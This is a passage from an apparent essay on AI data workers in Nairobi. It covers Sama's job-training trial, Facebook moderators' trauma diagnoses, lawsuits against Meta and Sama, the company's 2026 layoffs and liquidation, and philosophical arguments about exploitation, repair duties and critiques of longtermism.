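Sama, then called Samasource, grew out of a movement for "impact sourcing", the practice of hiring people from poor neighborhoods to do digital work for global clients. Workers were supposed to build skills, leave for better jobs and free their seats for others. In *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, Vota (2026) recalls that he and many development organizations believed in the idea. The Rockefeller Foundation gave Samasource about $1.6 million for its work in Kenya between 2009 and 2015. In 2017 the company reported that its workers' incomes rose fourfold in four years. But an audit the year before had found that only 32% of the former workers it sampled completed its follow-up survey, and people who are doing well may be more willing to answer.

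A trial avoids much of this problem by comparing similar people who did and did not get the chance of a job. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, worked with Sama to assign 1,115 applicants at random to three groups:

- 281 people received neither the training nor a referral (the control group).
- 286 people could take a free ten-day course in digital work.
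- 548 people could take the same course and also received a referral for a job at Sama.

The applicants were between 18 and 35, had finished high school and spoke English. Sama recruited mainly in low-income settlements, and about 60% of the applicants had no work when the study began. A referral was not a guarantee, since candidates still had to pass Sama's vetting, and about half of the referral group ever worked there. Interviewers phoned the participants about 16 months after the start and again after about two and a half years. The second round gave these results:

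| Outcome after 2.5 years | Control group | Training only, compared with control | Training and referral, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly earnings | 13,440 shillings | 15% higher, not statistically significant | 37% higher |
| Unemployment | 30% | 1 point lower, not statistically significant | 10 points lower |
| Weekly hours worked | 27 | 1 hour more, not statistically significant | 6 hours more |

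The 37% rise in earnings is an average over everyone with a referral, including those who never got a job at Sama. If the whole gain came through those jobs, each person who took one gained about 10,000 shillings a month on average, or roughly 74% of what the control group earned. Much of the gain came from having more work, since hours rose by 22% and earnings per hour by only about 12%.

Women gained most, earning 60% more than women in the control group, compared with 26% more for men. People with referrals also had more savings, relied less on money from relatives and rated their life satisfaction half a rung higher on a ten-rung ladder. When the pandemic reached Kenya in 2020, the control group's income fell sharply, but the referred group's income held up because Sama's staff could work from home.

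The course alone did little. After 16 months, people who had only the training were if anything doing worse than the control group, and Atkin and colleagues suspect that many were holding out for technical jobs that never came. The men later recovered, mostly by finding work in other industries, but the women did not. The trial gives strong evidence that training with a referral is better than no help, but weaker evidence that it raises earnings more than training alone. A gap as large as the one between the two trained groups would appear by chance about 8% of the time.

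Sama paid its entry-level staff about $301 a month including benefits, roughly 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage. With 22 nine-hour shifts a month, that is about $1.52 an hour, which is within the range Perrigo reported for the OpenAI project. So although this hourly pay shocked American readers, it was clearly more than young people in Nairobi could otherwise expect.

However, the trial is not enough to establish how harmful data work is. Atkin and colleagues describe jobs tagging images and classifying data for clients such as Google and Walmart, and they report no measure of trauma. People with referrals were less likely to name poor health as the reason they were out of work, but this does not measure post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya* dates the study to 2016–2020, so it ended before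 the OpenAI project began.

The trial also did not test what happens when Sama lets many people go at once. Participants who had worked at Sama and left still earned more than the control group, which suggests that the experience was useful elsewhere. But people choose when to leave, and those with good prospects may leave first. Vota points out that these participants left one at a time, while Sama was hiring for a large contract.

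### Trauma among Facebook moderators

Meta first hired Sama in 2017 to label data, and later had it moderate Facebook posts from a hub in Nairobi. Perrigo (2022), in *Facebook Content Moderators in Kenya To Receive Pay Rise*, reported that Sama raised moderators' pay by between 30% and 50%, two weeks after he exposed their pay and conditions in TIME. After the raise, the lowest-paid took home about $439 a month. The quick response suggests that Sama could afford to pay more, and that publicity can help raise wages in this industry.

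| Work | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Image annotation at Sama, 2020 | about $1.52, including benefits |
| Text labeling for OpenAI, 2021–2022 | $1.32 to $2, after tax |
| Facebook moderation at Sama, from March 2022 | at least $2.20, after tax |
| Facebook moderation in other countries, according to the Kenyan moderators | $18 to $20 |

The last row comes from court papers described in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026). Prices are lower in Nairobi than in the United States, so the gap in living standards is smaller than the gap in dollar pay, but the moderators looked at the same kind of material for about an eighth of the pay.

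One moderator told the court that nobody had warned him what the job would involve. One of the first videos he reviewed showed militants making five men dig their own graves and then killing them with machetes. He stayed because he did not want to lose a job he had just started. According to medical reports filed with the court and described in *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026), moderators at first had 70 seconds to judge each item, and later only 50. Their medical cover was worth about 50,000 shillings, or less than $400. Many had signed confidentiality agreements, which made it hard to tell their families, or even a therapist, what had upset them.

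Ian Kanyanya, who heads mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, examined former moderators for the lawsuit and diagnosed more than 140 of them with conditions including PTSD, anxiety and depression. According to the medical reports, 81% of those he examined had severe or extremely severe PTSD, and their symptoms lasted at least a year after they left the job. At least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication such as sleeping pills. Kanyanya concluded that their work for Facebook was the main cause.

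These figures don't show what share of all moderators the work harmed, because the people Kanyanya examined were suing their former employer and he had no comparison group of similar people in other jobs. For the same reasons, the diagnoses can't confirm the 50% chance of severe trauma assumed in the previous section's counseling example. But even if every other moderator was healthy, more than 140 people with serious illnesses is a lot of harm at a single outsourcing hub.

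Meta, Sama and Majorel, the contractor that took over the moderation work, dispute this account. They told the court that they had mental health professionals available for moderators. In Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees*, a Sama spokesperson also cited living wages, full medical benefits and on-site counseling by licensed practitioners. Both sides may be partly right, since counselors are little help to workers who have no time to see them. All four OpenAI labelers Perrigo interviewed said they lacked that time, and blamed the pressure to be productive.

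Moderators in rich countries have suffered too. The Christian Science Monitor's *'They should care about us'* notes that Facebook settled with its American moderators in 2020, and that the Kenyan case was the first known court challenge of its kind outside the United States. The Kenyan moderators were therefore disadvantaged partly by their exposure and pay, but also by having less access to redress. Six years after the American settlement, they were still arguing over whether they could hold Meta responsible.

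### The lawsuits in Kenya

Three groups of workers have sued Meta and Sama in Kenya's labor courts.

| Who sued | When | Main complaints | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Motaung, a former moderator | May 2022 | Human trafficking, poor mental health support, union busting | Ruling postponed in February 2026 |
| About 185 former moderators | March 2023 | Unfair dismissal, discriminatory hiring, low pay, trauma | Ruling postponed in February 2026 |
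| 30 former data workers | 2026 | Sexual and violent footage, gag agreements, unlawful redundancy | No ruling reported |

Motaung, a South African, led an attempt to unionize Sama's Facebook moderators in 2019. Vota quotes TIME's report that his dismissal letter accused him of putting Sama's relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama maintains that it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. His trafficking claim rests on job advertisements that allegedly drew people to Nairobi from elsewhere in Africa without warning them what the work was, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

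The second case began after Sama stopped moderating Facebook content in January 2023 and cut about 200 jobs. The moderators say Meta told Majorel not to hire them.

Most of the legal fight so far has been about whether Meta can be sued in Kenya. Nothias, a researcher at New York University, describes Meta's argument that it was incorporated in the United States and Ireland, did no business in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. Motaung's lawyers answered that Meta offers its services to Kenyans and earns advertising revenue there. In the larger case, a judge called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they reviewed posts with Facebook's own software. In June 2023, the court ordered Sama to keep paying the moderators and ordered Facebook to provide them with medical and psychiatric care.

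Meta agreed to mediation that August, but the talks failed. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lead lawyer, accused the companies of buying time. In December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal let both cases go to trial in Kenya. The ruling was an important victory for the workers, but it did not decide whether their allegations were true.

The newest case concerns 30 people who labeled data to train AI. One told the court that he saw only sexual material on his first day, although this was not in his job description. He and his colleagues later labeled footage from Meta's camera-equipped smart glasses. It is unclear how much money they want. Muthoni reports a claim of 3.6 billion shillings, or 100 million each, which would mean 36 claimants, while Odongo reports that almost 190 people are claiming the 3.6 billion.

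Mutemi also represents victims of ethnic violence in Ethiopia, who accuse Facebook of spreading hateful posts and removing them too slowly. Among other things, they want the company to hire more moderators with the right language skills. Understaffing may have harmed both the moderators and the people they were supposed to protect, so some spending could reduce both a production harm and a behavior harm.

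### 1,108 redundancies and a liquidation

Sama kept labeling data for Meta after 2023. In February 2026, workers revealed that they had been reviewing private footage from Meta's smart glasses. According to the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms linked to AI, the footage included nudity, sex, bathroom use and bank cards. Some of the people in it did not know anyone was recording them. Meta paused the work and then ended the contract.

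On April 16 Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi after trying and failing to keep its work for Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). A Kenyan workers' organization alleged that Meta ended the contract because workers had spoken out. WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* reported that Meta had not directly addressed the accusation. The timing is consistent with the allegation, but Meta was also facing a privacy scandal and questions from regulators in Britain and Kenya, and may have dropped Sama to limit the damage.

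At the 2020 rate of $301 a month, those 1,108 workers would have earned about $4 million a year. By ending one contract, Meta may have taken about as much money from data workers each year as donors spend on them worldwide, estimated in an earlier section at a few million dollars.

In November, TIME's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on a letter in which Sama told its creditors that it was winding down and selling its assets. Sama had lost its contract with Meta seven months earlier, after about nine years in which, as Vota describes, that one client had shaped the company. Defenders of outsourcing could still take the closure as a warning that litigation destroys the jobs that raised young people's incomes in the trial. But it is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed without seeing Sama's accounts, and a failing company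 has reasons to blame the people suing it.

The liquidation could also leave the plaintiffs with little to collect from Sama even if they win, because they would compete with its other creditors. How much they recover may then depend largely on whether the courts treat Meta as their employer.

### Gains and injuries in the same workforce

The trial and the diagnoses mostly concern different people, since the trial was of workers who tagged images and the diagnoses were of moderators who watched killings. Even so, the same worker can both gain and lose from data work. The moderators told the court that they came from poor backgrounds and needed the money, and their pay was better than that of ordinary annotators. When Sama dropped the traumatic OpenAI project, most of the labelers moved to work that paid less, and others lost their jobs.

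A good average can also hide severe injuries. Suppose 100 people take jobs at Sama. Ninety of them move up 0.8 rungs on the life-satisfaction ladder, and the other ten develop PTSD and fall 2.2 rungs. The average still rises half a rung, the same as in the trial. Nothing suggests that a tenth of the annotators were traumatized, but an average gain of half a rung would not rule it out.

The critics' factual claim therefore needs changing before it can do much to support an argument about justice. Workers in Nairobi did benefit from making AI, and many gained a lot compared with their other options. They also bore most of the serious risks, including lasting trauma and sudden job loss, while their clients paid little for the work and could leave. The next section is about whether an employer can wrong people whose incomes it raises.

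### What the workers want

According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, more than 150 moderators who had worked for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, formed Africa's first union of content moderators in May 2023. Workers have since campaigned through the courts as well as the union.

One dispute is about whether the workers may sue at all. In December 2024, Kenya's president announced that he would change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. A leader in parliament confirmed that technology companies had threatened to withdraw their investments unless the bill passed. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, 35 tech workers petitioned against the bill, saying that the Senate had denied them a proper hearing. The government's fear of losing jobs is understandable, given the redundancies of 2026. But if outsourcing firms became immune from such claims,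 their workers would carry even more of the risk.

Motaung is asking the court for mental health support as good as Facebook provides in other countries. The 30 data workers want compensation and a ruling that their confidentiality agreements are void. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that The Oversight Lab, an African advocacy group that supported the petition, called in November 2026 for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. In its statement *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*, the labor rights group Equidem accuses Meta of cutting its ties instead of correcting the harm.

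None of these demands would end data work in Kenya. The Oversight Lab called the layoffs devastating, which is consistent with the trial's evidence that the jobs were worth having. The workers and their allies want employers to keep the jobs and make them safer. They also want to hold someone with money responsible for the injuries.

### Mines and data centers

Miners have some of the strongest grounds for complaint, but AI's share of the responsibility is hard to measure. In *This Is What We Die For* (2016), Amnesty International and the Congolese group Afrewatch documented children in the Democratic Republic of Congo who earned a dollar or two for days of up to 12 hours in cobalt mining. Most cobalt goes into batteries for products such as phones and electric cars, so AI companies account for only part of the demand.

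Data centers place some of the burden on people in rich countries. In 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center accused Elon Musk's company xAI of running dozens of gas turbines without permits at its data center in southwest Memphis. The site is near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood with a long history of industrial pollution. Unlike Sama's staff, most people who live near a data center get no wage from it.

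## Exploitation, duties not to harm and repair

Someone who lives beside xAI's turbines in Memphis and gets nothing in return has a simpler complaint than a data worker in Nairobi whose income rose by a third. Unequal burdens aren't always unjust. Firefighters run more risk than office workers, but they may have no grievance if they knew the danger and their pay reflects it.

The data workers' burdens could be an injustice if the companies harmed the workers, took unfair advantage of them, or failed to repair damage the companies caused. Any of these would undermine premise 2 of the exclusion argument, at least as it applies to the companies' own money.

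### Harming and failing to help

Pogge (2007), in *Freedom from Poverty as a Human Right*, compares two rich people. One saves $80 by ignoring an appeal to sponsor a child in Mali, and the child dies. The other kills a child for $80. Nearly everyone judges the killer far more harshly, though a child dies in both cases. Philosophers say the killer broke a negative duty, a duty not to harm, while the other person at most neglected a positive duty to help.

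The line between harming people and failing to help them is hard to draw, as Pogge admits. Suppose your neighbor agrees to water your garden while you are away and then doesn't. If we look only at the week you were away, she did nothing and the drought killed your plants, but if we start from the day she agreed, she caused the damage by leading you to rely on her. Counseling for moderators is similar. An employer that hires people to watch killings all day and provides no counseling looks much more like it is harming them than failing to help them, even though the lack of counseling, considered alone, seems to be only a withheld benefit.

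Pogge's main claim is far broader. He argues that rich countries impose rules on the world economy under which severe poverty foreseeably continues, although modest reforms would prevent most of it. In his view, people who help impose those rules must work to reform them or compensate the victims. If he is right, Kenyans accept $2 an hour partly because others, including ordinary citizens of rich countries, have already wronged them.

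Pogge argues in *Baselines for Determining Harm* that we should compare people's situation with what they would have under just rules, not with the past. He is responding to the objection that life has been getting better for many poor people, as it did for those who got jobs at Sama. If American slaves had been eating better and getting whipped less each year by 1845, their claim to freedom would have been just as strong. Similarly, the rise in earnings at Sama doesn't prove that the workers got what they were due. But the comparison with slavery works because we already know that slavery is wrong. A critic of data work still has to say what a just employer would have provided, which is difficult for wages and much easier for the treatment of injuries.

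Steinhoff, in *Why 'We' Are Not Harming the Global Poor*, objects that Pogge moves too quickly from claims about states to claims about their citizens. A football team can break a rule by fielding too many players, though no single player could break it. Steinhoff also imagines Angela, who rules a lawless town. She taxes the residents, pays for schools and clinics, and uses some of the money to hire 100 men to push a rock onto a boarding house full of poor people. Seventy men would have been enough, so no one man made a difference, yet each is guilty of killing. The residents foresaw what she would do but paid their taxes because she jails anyone who refuses, and Steinhoff thinks they are guilty of nothing.

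His objection makes it hard to argue that every donor in a rich country has harmed data workers, but it doesn't excuse the companies. Their executives can find out how the people who make their products are living, and Pogge points out that harm remains foreseeable even if they never ask. Holding Meta responsible for untreated trauma doesn't require a theory of the world economy.

### A bad deal that beats no deal

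Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, which can happen even in a deal that leaves that person better off than no deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a hiker, lost in the desert, who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The water saves her life, but the seller still exploits her.

Taking most of the gains from a deal doesn't prove exploitation. Suppose a worker produces $10 of value an hour, would work for anything above $2, and gets $3. The deal creates $8 of gains an hour, and the employer keeps $7. But if the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of the gains from buying the water. If taking most of the gains were exploitation, she would be exploiting the seller. The gap between the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama and the $2 or less that workers took home therefore doesn't prove that the workers were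 exploited.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed a better test in 1996. A fair price is the one a competitive market would produce if neither side lacked important information or was under undue pressure. The hiker doesn't get that price because only one person is selling water and she will die without it.

Sama's wages might pass Wertheimer's test for a fair deal. The company calls $2 an hour fair for the region, according to the newspaper BusinessDay, and its entry-level pay was well above Kenya's minimum wage. Kuyumcuoğlu's *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* notes that Wertheimer looks only at the deal itself and ignores how rich or poor the two sides are. The philosopher Ruth Sample finds this approach too conservative. When thousands of people compete for a few jobs, even an honest market can produce very low pay.

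The secrecy about the risk of trauma is harder to defend. One moderator told a Kenyan court that nobody had warned him what the job involved. Applicants who knew this and had other options would have insisted on higher pay or proper care. Yet the people who labeled violent text for OpenAI earned roughly as much an hour as Sama's image taggers, with no clear premium for the danger. The deal therefore looks unfair by Wertheimer's test, even if $2 was a reasonable wage for safe work.

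Philosophers who defend sweatshops have an ingenious reply, which Matt Zwolinski in particular has developed. According to the "non-worseness claim", a deal can't be morally worse than no deal if:

- one side had every right to make no deal;
- both sides gain;
- both consent;
- nobody else suffers.

Meta had no duty to hire anyone in Nairobi. A company that hired nobody there did nothing for the city's young people, and few would blame it. It seems odd that Meta, which did more for them, should be guilty of something worse.

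Many moderators' situations don't meet these conditions. A person who earns more for two years and then can't work because of post-traumatic stress disorder may have lost more than they gained, and people can't properly consent to a danger that the employer hides. The puzzle remains for a worker who benefits overall. Suppose the job without counseling leaves a worker 3 points better off than not having the job. Counseling would cost the employer $1,000 and raise that gain to 5 points, but the employer refuses to pay for it.

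The worker is 3 points better off than she would be with no job but 2 points worse off than she would be with a fair one, and her employer keeps the $1,000 that should have paid for her care. In this sense, an exploiter can profit at the expense of someone who also gains.

Zwolinski could answer that withholding 2 points can't be worse than withholding all 5. But being free to stay away does not make someone free to do anything that is better than staying away. A surgeon has no duty to spend her holidays operating for free in a distant clinic, but if she goes, she must sterilize her instruments, even if her patients would rather risk an infection than miss the operation. Sterilizing is a small burden on her compared with the benefit to her patients, and counseling is a small burden on the company compared with the benefit to those who receive it.

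One can also accept the non-worseness claim without excusing Meta. If refusing care is wrong and hiring nobody is no better, then perhaps rich companies that create no jobs among poor people, including Meta's competitors, deserve more blame than they get.

The puzzle is more useful as a warning about remedies. The philosopher Allen Wood cautions that stopping an exploitative deal can leave the vulnerable person with something worse, as Sama's layoffs did for many of its staff. This is a good reason not to ban data work, but a weaker reason not to require counseling, especially where one large client dominates the market. If the law forbids bad terms, such a client may well offer better ones rather than give up the work.

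### Needs and power

Sample and another philosopher, Jeremy Snyder, explain exploitation through basic needs. On their view, an exploiter treats someone's need as a chance to profit instead of a reason to help. Critics ask how much this demands, since someone who buys an apple from a poor stallholder surely doesn't owe her a year's living costs. This difficulty is much smaller for a moderator's trauma, because the job itself creates the need and nobody is asking the employer to treat an unrelated illness.

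Nicholas Vrousalis thinks the main problem with exploitation is domination. On his account, exploiters enrich themselves by using their power over other people to make them obey, and this can be wrong even if the terms are fair. Data workers often describe their jobs this way. Joan Kinyua, who organizes data labelers in Kenya, recalls in the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that people could work a full month without pay and have nobody to report it to. A worker named Andrew says in AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* that he can be fired "any time of the day" and that someone else will take the job for the same pay.

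Richard Arneson objects that power over someone in need isn't enough for exploitation. A person who sells a sandwich to a hungry customer uses the customer's hunger to make money, and this is fine if the price is fair. He seems right that domination without unfair terms is hard to condemn as exploitation, but domination helps explain how unfair terms survive. A worker whom the company can replace tomorrow is poorly placed to demand counseling. The two accounts also suggest different remedies. A raise would make the terms fairer but leave Andrew just as easy to fire, so he would still need a union or a labor court to protect him.

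Some philosophers add that a person exploits someone only if they know, or at least should have known, that they are wronging them. This would excuse a client who had good reason to believe a contractor was treating its staff well. Meta can hardly use that excuse for anything that happened after its moderators went to the press in 2022.

### What a wrongdoer owes

Corrective justice concerns what a wrongdoer owes the person wronged to repair the wrong. Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, complains that effective altruists leave this subject out. Their best-known example, from Peter Singer, is a child drowning in a shallow pond whom a passer-by can easily save. Nobody asks how the child got there, which is sensible in an emergency but makes the example a poor model for people who are suffering because of past injustice. Someone who pushed the child in owes more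 than a rescue and should also pay the doctor afterward.

Someone who causes harm for a good reason may still have a duty to repair it. Pogge imagines a person who breaks into a stranger's hut to survive a blizzard. Breaking in is permissible, but the person must pay for the damage. OpenAI likewise had a good reason to get violent text labeled, but because it needed the work done, it should have made sure that the people who read the text got treatment.

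A company also cannot make it permissible to harm people by doing good in advance. In one of Steinhoff's examples, the head of a mining company hires a brutal security firm and then hires another firm to protect the local people from it. If the brutal firm kills someone anyway, the executive has broken a duty not to harm, however much he spent on protection. Likewise, an AI company that let its moderators fall ill would have wronged them even if it gave generously to safety research.

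It can be hard to prove who is owed what. Pogge describes a polluting factory whose neighbors die early of cancer five times as often as other people. No court could establish that the factory caused a particular death, yet we could estimate how many deaths it caused. The diagnoses of former Facebook moderators don't allow such an estimate, because the psychiatrist had no comparison group. A survey of moderators and similar workers could provide that comparison. The companies could then pay for the care of all their former moderators without determining whose illness came from the work.

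Sama's liquidation raises the question of whether its debts to workers disappear with it. Steinhoff quotes Pogge's example of two factories that each release a chemical into a river. Each chemical does little harm alone, but the mixture does a great deal. Pogge holds each owner responsible for all the harm that would have been avoided if that owner alone had stopped, so each is responsible for most of the total harm.

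The same reasoning applies to a client and its contractor. Fairwork's *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025) describes outsourcing firms that must deliver a lot of work quickly or lose their contracts. If moderators fell ill because a client set punishing targets and a contractor skimped on counseling, either company could have prevented much of the illness. Neither owes less because the other was also at fault, and if one goes bankrupt, the other's obligation stays the same.

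Contractors have a better excuse than their clients for treating workers poorly. Pogge observes that a company may fear losing business if it treats workers well while its competitors don't, and that laws binding every company remove this fear. A small outsourcing firm that paid for excellent care for its workers might well lose its next contract, whereas Meta chooses its contractors and can afford to pay them more.

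### What doubling pay would cost

Doubling pay of $301 a month for the 1,108 people in Sama's Nairobi redundancies would have cost about $4.0 million a year (1,108 × $301 × 12). The real figure could be lower. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta*, a survey with 57 responses from Kenyan data workers, found average monthly earnings of around $200, which would put the cost at $2.7 million.

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the three months to September, or about $490,000 a minute. The table uses that rate. The $1,000 for counseling is an assumption.

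| Measure | Yearly cost | Meta's revenue in |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 of counseling for each of the 1,108 workers | $1.1 million | 2 minutes |
| Doubling their pay | $4.0 million | 8 minutes |
| Doubling their pay, if the contractor charged Meta $10 for each extra $1 | $40 million | 82 minutes |
| Doubling the pay of a million data workers worldwide | $3.6 billion | 5 days |

Meta expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion on capital expenditures in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Doubling the 1,108 workers' pay would have added about 0.003% to that amount.

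The cost of repair is also small for a company of Meta's size. Muthoni reports that former data workers are claiming 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million) from Meta and Sama, which is about an hour of Meta's revenue. Xinhua reports that Meta also took a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement with American states over teenagers' mental health. That charge is about 350 times the workers' claim, though the settlement concerns far more people.

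None of this proves that justice requires double pay, and wages that high might lead some clients to send the work elsewhere. But Meta could have paid for decent care and much better wages without giving up any safety project it considered important. Such a company doesn't have to choose between treating workers properly and preventing a catastrophe.

Donors face a conflict between paying data workers more and funding other good work. Giving a million data workers a second salary would cost about twice the $1.85 billion that 13 funders of AI safety expected to spend in 2026, so donors would have to give up an enormous amount of that other work if they had to pay. The amount needed is the same whoever pays, so the conflict depends almost entirely on who has to pay it.

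### Companies and donors

If a factory owner poisons a village well, he can't justify refusing to clean it by saying that malaria kills more people than bad water. That may be true, but the villagers want him to repair the harm he caused, and the size of another problem doesn't change the fact that he caused it. Similarly, an AI company that neglects its moderators can't defend itself by saying that extinction would be worse. A later section considers how to treat duties not to harm and to repair harm as a limit on rankings.

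A donor with no connection to the well, by contrast, owes the villagers no repair, and if she can save more lives with malaria nets, she should probably buy those. For the same reason, a donor who had no part in data work can fund AI safety instead of counseling without wronging the workers.

Gilabert (2005) argues that this makes donors' duties look too weak. Causing poverty is enough to give someone a duty of justice to help the poor, but he thinks it isn't necessary, so rich people may owe such help even where they did no harm. If so, the donor's choice isn't mere charity. But a duty that comes from other people's poverty, rather than from anything the donor did, is owed to poor people generally, so it gives data workers no priority over a family without malaria nets.

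Few people have no connection to AI. A donor, for example, may use ChatGPT every day. Pogge thinks ordinary shoppers can't trace how each purchase affects poor people abroad, and concludes that they shouldn't try to make every purchase harmless. Chatbot users are in much the same position, though they can still support better labor laws.

### Safety researchers and invested funders

A safety researcher at an AI company has a closer connection than a user but usually less control than an executive. In Steinhoff's town, the men who push the rock are guilty and the taxpayers aren't. Researchers who study a finished model and have no say over contractors are more like the taxpayers. But Angela jails people who don't pay their taxes, whereas researchers chose their jobs and could find others.

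Other researchers are directly involved, because much safety work uses human labels. The Nairobi labelling project was itself meant to make ChatGPT safer. A researcher who decides which violent texts labellers must read, how many and by when helps set conditions that may injure them. The researcher should find out what care they get and change the plan if that care is inadequate. The importance of the research does not remove this duty, just as someone who breaks down a hut's door to survive a blizzard still owes the owner a new one.

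Researchers with no such role may still have a duty to speak up, because they can do so more safely than data workers. Williams and colleagues point out that companies are reluctant to lose highly paid employees, who can quickly find work with a competitor. They cite the Alphabet Workers Union, which represents both well-paid staff in Silicon Valley and low-paid contractors.

Speaking up still carries risks. Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, two designers at Amazon, kept their jobs after helping to organize a climate walkout. But early in the pandemic, Amazon fired both women within hours of a colleague inviting office staff to hear warehouse workers describe their conditions. The US labor board found the firings illegal, and the company later settled. So this duty has limits, and it need not require a researcher to resign, which might not help the moderators anyway.

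Funders who own shares in an AI company can be connected to harm it causes by controlling the company, by profiting from the harm, or both. A foundation that can appoint directors or win a shareholder vote has some responsibility for how the company treats its workers, while an investor with a tiny stake has almost none.

A person can profit from a wrong without exploiting anyone. Zwolinski describes a builder who charges a normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down. The builder profits from the crime, but this isn't exploitation, because the owner gets a fair return for the money. A safety organization that accepts a grant from an AI investor and does honest research with it resembles the builder. The investor does not, because if a company saves money by refusing care that it owes its workers, its shareholders gain money that should have gone to the workers and give them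 nothing in return.

A funder's gain may be small. Suppose a company wrongly saves $4 million a year. A funder with 0.01% of the shares gains $400 a year, which would hardly affect any ranking of causes. A funder with a quarter of the shares gains $1 million a year, and would have good reason to spend at least that much on the workers before spending the rest of its income on other causes. The OpenAI Foundation's stake is closer to that of the second funder.

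### The broken window and the dying stranger

Rethink Priorities uses an example to argue against giving justice automatic priority. Bill maliciously throws a rock through Ann's window. He can now either repair it or save Carl, a stranger, from an extremely slow and agonizing death, but not both. Ann has a valid claim against Bill, yet it seems clear that he should save Carl. Rethink Priorities adds that it would be immoral for Ann to insist on the repair.

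The case shows that a debt of justice doesn't always come before other people's needs. If an AI company had only $1,000 left, and could either pay for a moderator's counseling or be certain of preventing a death, it should prevent the death. Carl's claim is stronger than the moderator's, even though the moderator's is much stronger than Ann's.

Bill still owes Ann a window. Once Carl is safe, Bill should repair it and apologize for the delay. If he buys himself a new television first, Ann can fairly object that Carl's emergency is no longer the reason for the delay. Similarly, a company with billions to spend on data centers can pay for both counseling and safety research, so it doesn't have Bill's reason for making Ann wait.

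The harder problem is that there may always be another emergency like Carl's. Someone is dying painfully every day, and the risk from AI could last for decades. If each new emergency justified another delay, Bill would never repair anything, and any wrongdoer could avoid making amends by pointing to some other emergency. Bill could defend the delays only if he really gave each emergency everything he could spare, which very few people do and no AI company does.

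Carl is also certain to die unless Bill acts, and Bill is certain to save him if he does. A safety project may only lower a small probability, so the comparison raises again the earlier disagreement over whether tiny reductions in risk for billions of people can outweigh one person's serious injury. People who think such reductions can outweigh it might let a very poor company delay its repairs for a very effective safety project.

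Rethink Priorities used the case to ask whether philanthropists should lobby the US government to pay reparations for slavery instead of helping the global poor. But these philanthropists are more like a passer-by than like Bill. A passer-by who didn't break Ann's window can help Carl right away and owes Ann nothing afterward.

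## The charge that longtermist prioritization is an ideology

Critics of longtermism doubt that the people who rank AI's harms had no part in causing them. This matters because someone who had no part in a harm can, with a clear conscience, help people other than its victims. The philosopher Alice Crary, and Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in joint work, argue that the ranking comes from the same circles that are building AI and lets the industry look benevolent while it harms people. They treat longtermism as an ideology, a word that covers several accusations requiring different kinds of evidence.

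### Three ways to criticize an ideology

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025) traces the term to the French thinker Antoine Destutt de Tracy, who used it around 1800 for a science of ideas that would free people from error. Napoleon made it an insult for reformers who wanted to reorder society by abstract reasoning. Marx and Engels applied it to thinkers who imagine that ideas develop independently of the material conditions that shape them. In everyday speech it can mean any political outlook, and in that sense a campaign for data workers also has an ideology.

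The critics use "ideology" in a critical sense, to mean a set of beliefs that helps keep an unjust arrangement in place, often by hiding the injustice. The philosopher Sally Haslanger quotes a definition by Tommie Shelby on which an ideology must misrepresent important social facts and, through that distortion, create or sustain unjust relations. For example, the belief that labeling violent text is easy work that harms nobody could form part of an ideology, because it is false and makes low pay and missing counseling look normal.

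Buchanan and Levinson (2025), in *Theories of Ideology*, set out three kinds of criticism that the philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished:

- **Epistemic:** people form, spread or accept the beliefs in a defective way. Longtermists, on this charge, use a method that hides injustice.
- **Functional:** the beliefs support an unjust order. Longtermism, on this charge, serves AI companies and their owners.
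- **Genetic:** the history of the beliefs gives us reason to reject them. Longtermism, on this charge, has roots in eugenics and grew on technology money.

Each charge can be true without the others. For example, the claim that jobs at Sama raised young people's incomes is true, but a company can still use it to fend off a lawsuit. Philosophers also disagree about which charges matter. Leiter Reports (2016), the philosopher Brian Leiter's blog, notes that the origin of an ideology is irrelevant on Haslanger's account.

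### Gebru and Torres on eugenics and the AI race

In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, Gebru (2022) makes the functional charge that effective altruism is driving the AI research agenda and creating a race to spread harmful systems, all in the name of safety. She also describes the movement as overwhelmingly white and male, though its demographics don't show that its arguments are wrong.

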